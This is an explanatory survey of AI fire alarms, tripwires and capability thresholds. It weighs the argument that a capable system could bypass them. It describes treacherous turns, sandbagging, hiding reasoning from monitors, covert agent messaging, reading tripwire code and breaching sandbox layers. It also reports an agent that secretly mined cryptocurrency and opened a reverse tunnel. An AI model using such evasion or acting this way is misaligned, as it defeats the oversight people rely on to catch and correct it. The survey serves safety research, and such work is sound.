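# Fire alarms and tripwires for dangerous AI capabilities: how they work and whether a capable system could bypass them

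## What AI fire alarms and tripwires are

An AI fire alarm or tripwire detects when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has become dangerous and prompts a person or another machine to respond. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped to guide, notes that even the developers of an AI model often cannot predict which new abilities it will acquire. If nobody can tell beforehand when a system will become dangerous, the next best thing is to detect the danger quickly and have a response already planned.

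The main objection to AI alarms is that an AI system, unlike smoke, may be able to reason about the detector watching it. It might hide from the detector, tamper with it, or talk people out of responding (any of these is a "bypass"). The strength of this objection depends on the kind of alarm, and people use the same few words for at least three kinds.

### Three things that share a name

The phrase "fire alarm", in its AI sense, comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. In Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the point about ordinary fire alarms is that they do more than inform. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell. But the bell creates common knowledge: everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has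 heard it, and so nobody looks foolish for walking out. A fire alarm for AI would be a public sign that did the same, one after which a minister or the head of a laboratory could call for drastic action without seeming hysterical. It need not be a device at all. An accident could do the job, or a startling test result. (The essay itself concerned one particular piece of news, that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is close. AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches or beats people at almost every cognitive task. The term stretches readily to any sign that AI has become dangerous enough to act on.)

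A containment tripwire is a mechanism in or around an AI system that triggers a set response when a set condition is met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Tripwire*, a short reference entry by plex and Dakara, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (a tendency to act against what people intend) in an advanced AI and shuts the AI down automatically. That definition is a little too narrow, because some of Bostrom's tripwires react to ability alone, whatever the system intends, and the response can stop short of shutdown, such as a human review. A tripwire can work without the public hearing about it.

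A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must take a stated measure. Thresholds usually form part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, protection Y will be in place. Policy writers also call these thresholds tripwires. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is about where "the tripwires should be", meaning which abilities ought to trigger a commitment. This kind of tripwire is not built into the AI system. Someone tests the model, and the result obliges an organisation to keep its commitment.

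One event could set off all three. If a model under test broke into a computer it had no permission to use, a tripwire might cut its network connection within a second. Over the following week, the developer's staff might conclude that the model had passed a threshold for hacking ability. The news might or might not persuade anyone outside the company that it was time to act. The first response depends on software, the second on an institution and the third on a whole society, so success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next.

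### The five parts of an alarm

Every alarm needs five parts: a sensor, a threshold at which the sensor's reading counts as trouble, a channel that alerts whoever or whatever must respond, the response itself, and some protection against tampering.

In a common household smoke detector, the sensor is a small chamber where smoke particles scatter a beam of light onto a photocell. The threshold is the amount of scattered light that triggers the circuit, set high enough that most smoke from toast doesn't set it off. The channel is a loud horn, and the response is that people get out of the house. The detector has little protection against tampering beyond a chirp when the battery runs low and perhaps, in a school corridor, a plastic cage. It needs little because a fire cannot plan to evade or disable it. Tampering comes instead from residents who are tired of false alarms and take the battery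 out.

Some tests check whether an AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

The sensor in such a case is a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. One form is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without, for example with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps. A model that refuses a question or lacks a tool may look weaker than it is, so testers use prompts, tools or further training to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that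 they comply with the European Union's AI Act, defines elicitation as systematic work to enhance a model's capabilities so that testers can measure their full range.

The threshold is meaningful help to a novice. The companies acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed it, rather than waiting for proof that it had. This approach can cause false alarms, but it is fairly sensible where one miss could kill a great many people. The companies' doubts also had some basis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that leading language models had surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

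The testers report the result to the people who decide whether to release the model. Under the European code, the result also goes to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, in a Model Report. In 2025, the response was to add safeguards and release the model. Holding it back would have been a stricter response.

Unlike a fire setting off a smoke detector, an AI model could tamper with the test meant to detect its dangerous capabilities. The European code suggests that testers keep test questions out of the model's training data, rerun tests under varied conditions, read through what the model did, and measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight. Its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees.

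The five parts work in series, so the alarm fails if any one of them fails. If each part independently worked nine times out of ten, the whole alarm would work only about six times out of ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Assuming independence is generous, because faults in a household device occur more or less at random, while an AI system trying to defeat an alarm could look for the weakest part and target only that one.

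### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A sensor can detect a system's capabilities or its tendencies. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Tendencies, which the technical literature calls propensities, are what the system is inclined to do with those abilities. For example, a locksmith is capable of breaking into most houses on a street but may have no tendency to do so.

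The European code lists capabilities and propensities separately. Its fourteen kinds of capability include offensive hacking, automating AI research, and the ability to recognise when the model is being evaluated. Its ten propensities include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. The code adds a further category, affordances, which covers the conditions in which the model operates, including which tools it has, how many people use it, and how closely anyone supervises it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

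According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the 2026 document, evaluators need to test both a system's capabilities, to find the hazard, and its propensities, to judge how likely the hazard is to cause harm. An alarm based only on capabilities will go off for a powerful system that would never hurt anyone, and one based only on propensities may miss a system that behaves well today but could do enormous damage tomorrow.

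The distinction between capability and tendency is less clear in practice than in theory. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A test therefore reveals a system's capability only if the system tries. If a model tends to hold back on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, evaluators who miss that tendency will underestimate what the model can do.

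### Bostrom's vocabulary

Much of the language in this debate comes from *Superintelligence*. The book also uses "sandbox", an older and common computing term for an isolated environment in which developers can run or test a program while limiting its effect on the outside world. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom tells a story in which researchers test a promising AI in a sandbox. The AI behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it grows more intelligent. When the researchers let it out, it turns on them.

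In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed without cooperating. The system may plan this from the start, but it can also happen without any initial secret plan. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it pursues this goal by being useful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This version poses a different problem for alarms, because an inspector who searched the early system for hostile plans would correctly find none. The system forms the plan only later, and if it is not yet strong enough to act on it, it may conceal the plan until it is.

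The term for "strong enough" is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to the book, paraphrases as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI that already had this advantage could ignore any alarm, so a useful alarm must sound earlier. People disagree about whether any single project could get that far ahead. In a guest contribution to the same instalment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely. If he is right, people may still be able to respond to a late alarm.

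Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a very capable AI into two groups, capability control and motivation selection. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. Tripwires are a form of capability control, along with boxing (cutting the system off from the world), stunting (keeping it slow or ill-informed) and incentives (arranging its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating). A chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes three types of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of the box. Ability tripwires react when regular tests show that the system has gained a new skill, is improving unusually fast, or is nearing some threshold. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious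 changes, for example in how it represents its final values.

Content tripwires belong in the same family as other tripwires, even though they examine the system's goals, because no tripwire changes those goals. It only ends the run, which removes the system's opportunity to act on them. The method could therefore work on an AI with terrible goals, but after the shutdown the developers would still have an AI with terrible goals, or no AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a later instalment of the reading guide, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence while some less careful group builds another without them. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

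Bostrom thought tripwires were useful, mainly during development and alongside other methods, but he had two doubts about them. An advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody had foreseen, and developers might lose patience with one that kept interrupting their work and disable it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reply to the first doubt that security boundaries inside the container could keep an AI from disabling its tripwires, or even from learning which ones exist.

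### Yudkowsky's two claims

Discussions of AI alarms usually cite Yudkowsky as a sceptic, but people often confuse two of his claims.

The 2017 essay claims that no public signal short of AGI itself will be clear enough to settle the matter. There may be many warning signs, but people will always be able to dispute them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, makes a second claim, that a sufficiently capable system will defeat the safeguards of less capable people. Yudkowsky argues that such a system can choose its visible behaviour to deceive them, including about how intelligent it is, and that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs". He thinks people are not on course to achieve safety in time, on a first attempt that they cannot repeat, though he does not say that safety is impossible in principle.

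The first claim is about people and would hold even if the AI were completely passive. Governments could still disagree about what a detector's reading meant, even if no machine could fool the detector and every government could see the reading. The second claim is about the AI. People who are ready to act on any warning are still unprotected if the AI can disable the alarm. Evidence about one claim is therefore weak evidence about the other. For example, a model's failure to hide its abilities from testers counts a little against the second claim, but is almost no evidence about whether a government would act on the test.

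The remedies also differ. An if-then commitment addresses the first claim. It lets people argue about what counts as danger before the danger arrives, when they can agree on a threshold without having to admit that anyone has crossed it. But it offers no protection against a system that can control its own test results.

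## The argument that a capable system would bypass its alarm

Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently capable system will defeat its safeguards rests on several assumptions, and some are much safer than others. Applied to alarms, the argument runs like this:

1. The system has aims that the alarm would frustrate.
2. The system knows, or infers, that the alarm exists.
3. The system is at least as able as the people who designed the alarm.
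4. The system can therefore hide from the alarm, tamper with it, or persuade people to ignore it.

The conclusion is that the alarm catches only systems too weak to need catching.

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a story that begins years before an AI is tested in a sandbox. Driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and predictions of disaster keep turning out wrong. People conclude that smarter machines are safer, which is true until the pattern suddenly reverses. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The sensors work throughout the story, and their readings are good because the AI actually behaves well until the treacherous turn.

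Yudkowsky puts more weight on concealment. In the transcript of a 2021 online chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicts that a very intelligent system would cover up any manipulation of people, because "hide what you are doing" is a strategy that helps with almost any goal. *AGI Ruin* adds that "the human operators are not secure systems". Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

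### Testing the premises

The premise about aims can hold without malice, because a system that plans ahead will reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. It therefore has a reason to avoid a shutdown and anything likely to cause one. People disagree about whether present training methods produce systems with lasting aims of this kind, and the argument has little force for systems that lack them. For example, a model might be able to help a novice make a pathogen but have no goal beyond answering the question in front of it. The danger then comes from its users, and because the model has no reason to fool a test, its testers face only the ordinary difficulties of testing.

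A model can also bypass an alarm without aiming to. Suppose developers penalise a model during training whenever a detector picks up a harmful thought. Yudkowsky points out that this favours both harmless thoughts and harmful thoughts that the detector misses. Training can therefore leave the detector unable to catch the model's harmful thoughts.

Bostrom describes a stranger case, in which an AI has goals but is indifferent to the alarm and its own shutdown, because it expects its builders to replace it with a new system that has similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it place more trust in the next system. This could advance the AI's goals even if the alarm sounded and everyone responded.

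The premise that the system knows about its alarm is plausible in a weak form. Developers publish their testing policies and train models on enormous quantities of internet text, so a model could readily learn that people monitor AI systems. Knowing where a particular alarm is, what it measures and how much it takes to set it off requires far more specific information, which Babcock and colleagues hoped to keep from the system with security boundaries. A system that suspects an alarm but can't tell which of its actions the alarm covers must behave well everywhere to be sure of avoiding detection, as its developers want. This deterrence lasts only as long as the system thinks detection is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, say that current models still sometimes mistake tests for reality, and that this period is already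 starting to end.

Ability consists of many different skills, but the premise about ability treats it as a single quantity. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, notes in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a model with the same exam score as a person will often do a related job quite differently. He expects different skills to pass the human level at different times. Even Yudkowsky allowed in the 2021 chat that someone could in principle build a system that was superhuman at designing proteins but worse than a human at psychological manipulation. Such a system could be extremely dangerous and still be bad at persuading a guard not to shut it down.

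The designers also have advantages other than intelligence. They can take months, inspect the system's outputs and use other AI systems to help, while the system may get one attempt against a detector it has never seen. Yudkowsky replies that such advantages count for little in a domain people don't understand. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, but human psychology is far more complex. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the plans for an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could influence people by means they understand just as little. If he is right, an alarm is stronger the less it depends on anyone's judgement, so a switch that cuts the power whenever a certain cable carries a signal would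 be harder to bypass than a committee that reads reports.

Even if all three premises hold, the system could still fail to bypass the alarm. A system as capable as the alarm's designers has some chance of defeating it, but would need a large advantage over them to be nearly certain of success. A system much less capable than the designers overall might still defeat a weak alarm if doing so requires only a skill it has.

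### Which ability comes first

The conclusion follows only if no system is ever both dangerous and catchable, an assumption missing from the numbered steps. Suppose for simplicity that ability runs along a single scale. Let T be the level at which the alarm sounds, B the level at which a system can bypass the alarm, and D the level at which a system can do the harm the alarm is meant to prevent.

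The conclusion holds for a system already past B. The alarm will be quiet whether the system is safe or dangerous, so its silence is not evidence of either. Installing an alarm at that stage may do harm, since people tend to find silence reassuring.

A system that is still improving has to pass through the lower levels of capability first, and the outcome depends on the order in which it reaches the three points.

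| Order, from lowest ability to highest | What happens as the system improves |
|---|---|
| T, D, B | The alarm sounds before the system is dangerous, and still works for a while afterwards |
| T, B, D | The alarm sounds early. If people carry on regardless, its later silence means nothing |
| D, T, B | The alarm sounds late, but it does catch a dangerous system |
| B before T, wherever D falls | The alarm may never give a reading that anyone should trust |

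If the order is T, B, D, the alarm does catch only systems too weak to be dangerous. It can still be useful, just as a smoke detector is useful when it goes off while the smoke is too thin to hurt anybody. An alarm that sounds at T warns developers that their next system, or the one after it, may be able to defeat the alarm, and they waste that warning only if they carry on as before.

However, progress comes in steps, and one step could jump the whole gap between T and B. Let Δ be the largest rise in ability between one check and the next. If B − T is at least Δ, some check must happen while the system's ability is in that gap. When a check first shows the system at or above T, its ability was below T at the previous check and has risen by at most Δ since. Its ability is therefore below T + Δ, and so below B.

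Barak cites a trend, measured by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. Suppose that an alarm sounds for a system that can do 8-hour tasks, and that a system able to do 32-hour tasks could defeat it. On this trend, AI would take about a year to go from 8-hour to 32-hour tasks, and a developer who tests every six months would get two reliable readings in that time. If task length instead grew sixteenfold every six months, the same developer could measure 4 hours in one test and face a 64-hour system in the next, without any reliable warning in between.

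Designers can lower T, though this causes more false alarms, or raise B by making the alarm harder to defeat. They can shrink Δ by testing more often or by enlarging their models in smaller steps. But no source gives them the value of B, and a system that had passed it would be unlikely to reveal this.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses, for lack of better information, that deliberate deception would appear about midway through the problems of superintelligence. About half the problems would then first appear before it, while systems still show their faults openly, and the rest after it.

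### The speed and smoothness of progress

Whether an alarm gets an accurate reading between T and B depends heavily on how AI will advance, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in a very short time (they called this "foom"). Hanson expected many small innovations, spread over many companies, so that no single system would get far ahead. If Yudkowsky was right, a system might go from T to B between two tests. On Hanson's view, testers would get many readings on many systems, and would have other AIs of similar strength to help with the monitoring.

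In the 2021 chat Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further toward his end of the dispute than his own position was. Surprisingly simple systems had begun to generalise, and they improved quickly with more computing power. But he also said that if computing power alone can carry AI to human level and somewhat beyond, AI might remain at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before any runaway self-improvement began. Such a period would favour alarms, though he added that it wasn't clear this period would help.

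Later that year Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who expects progress to be very fast but smooth. Christiano measures smoothness by economic growth, and expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In such a world, people would live with powerful but beatable AI systems before unbeatable ones, and would get a lot of practice at testing them. Yudkowsky doubts that people can use smooth trends to predict when a qualitatively new ability will appear. In *AGI Ruin* he cites human history as a precedent. Farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year climb in human capability, and people still pursued roughly what natural selection had favoured. They stopped doing so when contraception and many other technologies arrived in one burst.

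MIRI's view has changed little since then. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) expects AI of human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, and notes that in board games AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. One reader objected that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests how much the risk could depend on how long AI stays near human level.

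Speed can defeat an alarm even when progress is smooth. To show that self-improvement would still take time, Barak imagines AI systems that train their own successors, the first in eight months, the next in four, the next in two, and so on. He sees no sign yet that AI is heading this way. In his example, the entire infinite series takes sixteen months, but every generation after the fourth arrives within the sixteenth month. A testing programme that needs a month per model would keep up for a little over a year and then be too slow to be useful.

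Smooth growth in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the discussion under Barak's post, one participant imagines an AI whose estimate of its chance of seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and which tries only when the estimate crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 23%, the AI behaves well for twenty-two days and tries to seize power on the twenty-third. A tripwire for bad behaviour would have nothing to detect until then. A capability test could track the daily increase if the AI didn't sandbag.

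### Auditing the deception

A system that deceives people has to compute the deception, and developers can record every number in the computation. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have heard this reply from many people in the industry, including the leaders of some AI companies. On this view, however clever its plan, the AI must think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, which gives the operators a chance to notice.

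The reply is a good one. No interrogator can copy a suspect's brain, run it a thousand times with slightly different questions and compare the recordings, but AI developers can do roughly that with a model. Deception may also take extra work, since the system must choose what it really wants to do and then construct an innocent account of it. (Merely measuring how much computing a system uses won't expose the extra work, because nobody knows how much an honest answer to a hard question should take.)

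The recordings are hard to interpret. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that nobody had solid real-world evidence of deceptive or power-seeking AI, because developers couldn't catch models "red-handed" thinking such thoughts. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin the same year that he had given up hoping to reverse-engineer a model completely, and he now sees this research as one useful tool among many. Some of the simplest methods have worked best, including probes, which are small classifiers for detecting a particular pattern in a model's internal activity.

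An alarm could work by detecting a single pattern that usually accompanies deceptive planning, without a complete reading of the model's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that researchers might, with extreme luck, build alarms that go off in a fraction of the cases. They worry more that engineers would then retrain the model until the alarm stops going off. In *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?* they say that when OpenAI tried training a model to have no thoughts about cheating, it learned to hide the thoughts instead of learning not to cheat.

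This is a strong argument against training on an alarm's output but a weaker one against having the alarm, because a developer can keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide when to stop. Even then, there would be some selection for models that evade the detector. If the developer discards every model that sets it off and tries again, the developer will eventually get a model that doesn't, either because that model is honest or because the detector doesn't work on it.

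### Evading the alarm every time

A system with something to hide must evade the alarm every time, because a single detection is enough to expose it. If an alarm catches just 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a system that makes 100 of them has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection. Barak adds that many copies of many models, from several companies, will be running at once. Even if each one correctly calculates when to act, people will probably detect some of them.

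Repeated attempts make detection much more likely only if the alarm's chances of catching each one are largely independent. Copies of a model are identical, so an alarm with a blind spot that lets one attempt through will probably miss the next, and a hundred attempts may give it little more than one real chance. A patient system also doesn't need to make a hundred attempts. Barak finds it odd to expect perfect concealment from AIs that are perfect at nothing else. That seems fair about hiding abilities, because a system that sandbags must fail convincingly. Hiding an intention is easier because it mostly means behaving well, which developers train models to do anyway.

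Developers replace their models often, so a model that waits may never get its chance. To wait anyway, it would have to care about what some later model achieves, which is an unusual motive. Bostrom's AI that is indifferent to its own shutdown has this motive, but Barak doubts that a model would have a single covert goal, identify with its successors, and hide its intentions for several generations on their behalf. Models without this motive might act early. Another participant in the discussion points out that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to come along soon. This would be a terrible risk, but nine times out of ten the attempt would fail and people could learn from it.

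### Early failures and the first critical try

*Preparing for a warning shot* lists uneven ability among the reasons to expect such failures. A system that is brilliant at some parts of a plan and poor at others is likely to fail visibly, and short of catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, build a broader case on the same idea. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people find and correct faults. They say that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way, without a grand solution.

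Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from early systems, but he argues that the lessons must carry over to a situation in which the first serious failure may allow no second try. Replying to Barak, he describes a gap between a stage when "you can observe your failures and learn from them" and one when "failure kills the observer". He argues that people must still cross this gap even if progress is gradual. In *AGI Ruin* he says that practically all of the real danger comes from having no second try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which ideas were sound.

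The book's online supplement compares the problem to making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the trial simply because the townspeople can still beat him up. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave them power over him. In Barak's version, Bob starts as an intern and rises slowly, perhaps becoming the real mayor of a real town and then the ruler of a province, and he faces real temptations throughout. Barak thinks it highly unlikely that a treacherous Bob would never slip, but he thinks people might see the slips and explain them away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

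Another participant raises a harder case for Barak. In it, every scheming AI above a certain level can wait for its chance without being detected, but AIs can take over only at some higher level. People can then study only the clumsier schemers, and must hope that what they learn applies to those that hide well. In this case the alarm has sounded, people have carried on, and the systems have passed B on the way to D.

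Even an accurate reading is of little use to people who can't interpret it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to OceanGate, the company whose submersible *Titan* carried sensors to monitor its hull. On a dive in July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. After a few more dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had working sensors, but it lacked a theory of carbon-fibre hulls that it could have used to work out which readings were dangerous, and so where to put the threshold.

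The argument about the first try is still less damaging to alarms than to attempts at making AI safe. A method of giving an AI good aims has to work on both sides of Yudkowsky's gap, while an alarm has to work only on the near side, as long as people stop when it sounds. But nobody knows where the gap begins. Yudkowsky and Soares picture AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings five times as much money and the top one explodes and kills everyone. An alarm must sound below the top rung, and its designers have no earlier ladder to tell them how high that is. They have to guess, and they can't safely use trial and error to find out whether they guessed too high.

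### What would count against the argument

Barnett and colleagues object to this whole style of reasoning. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions that could turn out to be wrong about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory with no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

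The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against the loosest form of the bypass argument, in which a silent alarm means the system is hiding and a sounding alarm means the system was too weak to matter. No reading could count against this version, so no reading supports it.

One defence, in the comments under the essay, is that a logical argument is still an argument, and that there are good reasons to expect some behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. This is right about part of the bypass argument. If a system has the goal of defeating an alarm and is able to, the alarm's silence is not evidence of safety, and no experiment will overturn that. But whether any real system has that goal, and whether it gains the ability before the alarm sounds, are questions of fact.

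A contest between two teams could directly test the claim that models become able to bypass alarms early. One team would build some models with hidden aims and some without, and the other would try to tell them apart without knowing how many there were of each. If the second team kept succeeding as the models grew more capable, that would be evidence against the claim, while success with only the weaker models would support it.

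Barak makes a testable prediction that if efforts to make AI safe are falling short, the harm will grow roughly exponentially, and people will see many bad outcomes well before an extinction. He says he would move closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view if AI systems crossed some threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way, or if a new route to ever greater intelligence appeared that needed no extra computing power. When he asked what present-day evidence would move the other side, one participant named near-zero failure rates on safety tests, or a full understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, but said that neither would probably change their overall view.

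Near-zero failure rates would be ambiguous in any case. Barak hopes to drive bad tendencies down to zero. But a researcher who co-wrote a study of scheming with him warns in the same discussion that observed misbehaviour will fall to zero by default as models become more aware of their situation, and that this will look like progress. Counting failures can't show whether a model has lost its bad tendencies or behaves well only when it believes it is being watched. A tester would have to change that belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

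## Tripwires built into a system's surroundings

Engineers can put alarms in the computers around an AI system to detect what it does to files, networks and other programs. These alarms work even when nobody is testing the system, and they don't depend on its answers.

Early designs assumed a system that could take very few actions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, studied an "Oracle AI", which people would keep in a sealed box and use only to answer questions in text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to their *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), describes several "checks and balances" for detecting the early stages of dangerous behaviour so that people can shut the oracle down. The paper assumes that a useful oracle would be considerably more intelligent than its programmers and would recognise simple tricks.

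One of these checks is a random audit. People ask the oracle only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time. Afterwards, they pick perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and check them exhaustively. The oracle can't treat the test questions differently, because nobody has chosen them yet when it answers. If it lies in 1% of its answers, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it lies once in a million answers, it passes 99.9% of the time. The audit is therefore very good at detecting frequent lies but is very unlikely to catch an oracle that lies only once, when it matters.

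An AI agent is a model that uses tools and runs programs to carry out a task over many steps, and each step can leave a trace. To build an alarm around an agent, engineers install software outside its control that records events such as network connections, file changes and password use. They then write rules, for example that the agent may contact only three named addresses. If an event breaks a rule, the software cuts the connection, freezes the agent or alerts a person.

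The alarm can miss anything the rules permit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that passed messages to one another through a software repository. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught them, because the repository was on the list. A rule that let agents read from the repository but not write to it could have caught them, if the records showed whether each agent was reading or writing.

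### Technical and semantic tripwires

The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, the most complete of the early designs, divide tripwires into two kinds. One kind, the technical tripwire, reacts to features of a system's operation that don't depend on how it thinks, such as whether it has modified itself. For example, an engineer could compute a digital fingerprint of the system's program files every minute and stop the run if the fingerprint changes without an authorised update.

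A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of a system's thoughts or plans. Babcock and colleagues compare it to an "assert" statement, a line of code that halts a program if something that should always be true turns out to be false. A bank's program might assert that no withdrawal exceeds the customer's limit. Similarly, a semantic tripwire might assert that none of the AI's current plans involves deceiving its developers.

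To write that line, a programmer must know where the AI keeps its plans and in what form. Babcock and colleagues admitted that nobody could yet design the contents of semantic tripwires, because researchers had not developed most of the algorithms that advanced AI would use. They advised working instead on technical tripwires and on where to place both kinds.

Language models that write out their reasoning have since made a rough semantic tripwire possible. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. The method works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

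Technical tripwires are cruder, but they can catch things that nobody thought to look for. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests shutting down an AI if its score in a simulation is much higher than expected, on the assumption that it has broken out of the simulation and changed the score directly. Developers can use this rule without knowing how an AI would break out, but the rule would also shut down an AI that had merely found a brilliant strategy.

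Something similar happened at the Chinese company Alibaba during the training of an agent called ROME. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred, so the team compared their times with the training logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Although none of its tasks called for it, the agent had diverted processors to mining and opened a "reverse tunnel" to an outside computer, a kind of connection that can let outsiders past a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic.

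The firewall caught this behaviour without any information about the agent's goals, and before the team had noticed anything wrong in its measures of training progress. But it could show only that the servers were doing something forbidden. People had to work out that the agent was responsible, and they did so only after the behaviour had recurred several times.

### Keeping the alarm out of reach

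Babcock and colleagues want a security boundary between an AI and its tripwires. The boundary has to stop the AI from reading the tripwires' code as well as from changing it. A program can normally read its own memory, so a tripwire inside the program should sit in a part of memory that the AI can't read. Otherwise the AI could study the tripwire and plan around it.

Security engineers usually distrust secrecy as a defence, since attackers tend to find out how a system works once it is in use. Babcock and colleagues argue that AI containment is different because developers control everything the AI learns from, and can withhold hardware manuals and books on computer security or even negotiation. This argument is weaker now that language models learn from so much of the internet. Developers can still keep details secret, such as which events trigger an alarm on a given machine. But Babcock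 and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that can run experiments may work out its surroundings for itself.

The guidelines also assume that any single barrier will have a flaw. When Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxing products in a public database of software flaws, every one they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Even in a laboratory disconnected from the internet, an AI could still tamper with the tests and monitors inside. The guidelines propose several dissimilar, nested layers of isolation, with detectors in the outer layers. An AI that breaks through the innermost layer sets off an alarm by running code where no code should be, and the developers can shut it down before it gets further.

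Detecting failed attempts also stops an AI from building on its progress. Suppose there are three layers, and each attempt to break through a layer has a 1% chance of success. An AI that can keep trying, and never has to break through the same layer twice, needs about 300 attempts on average to get out. If every failure triggers a shutdown and a fresh start from a clean copy, the AI must break through all three layers in a row, and its chance of doing so is one in a million (0.01³) on each run. Developers should stop restarting such a system long before the millionth run.

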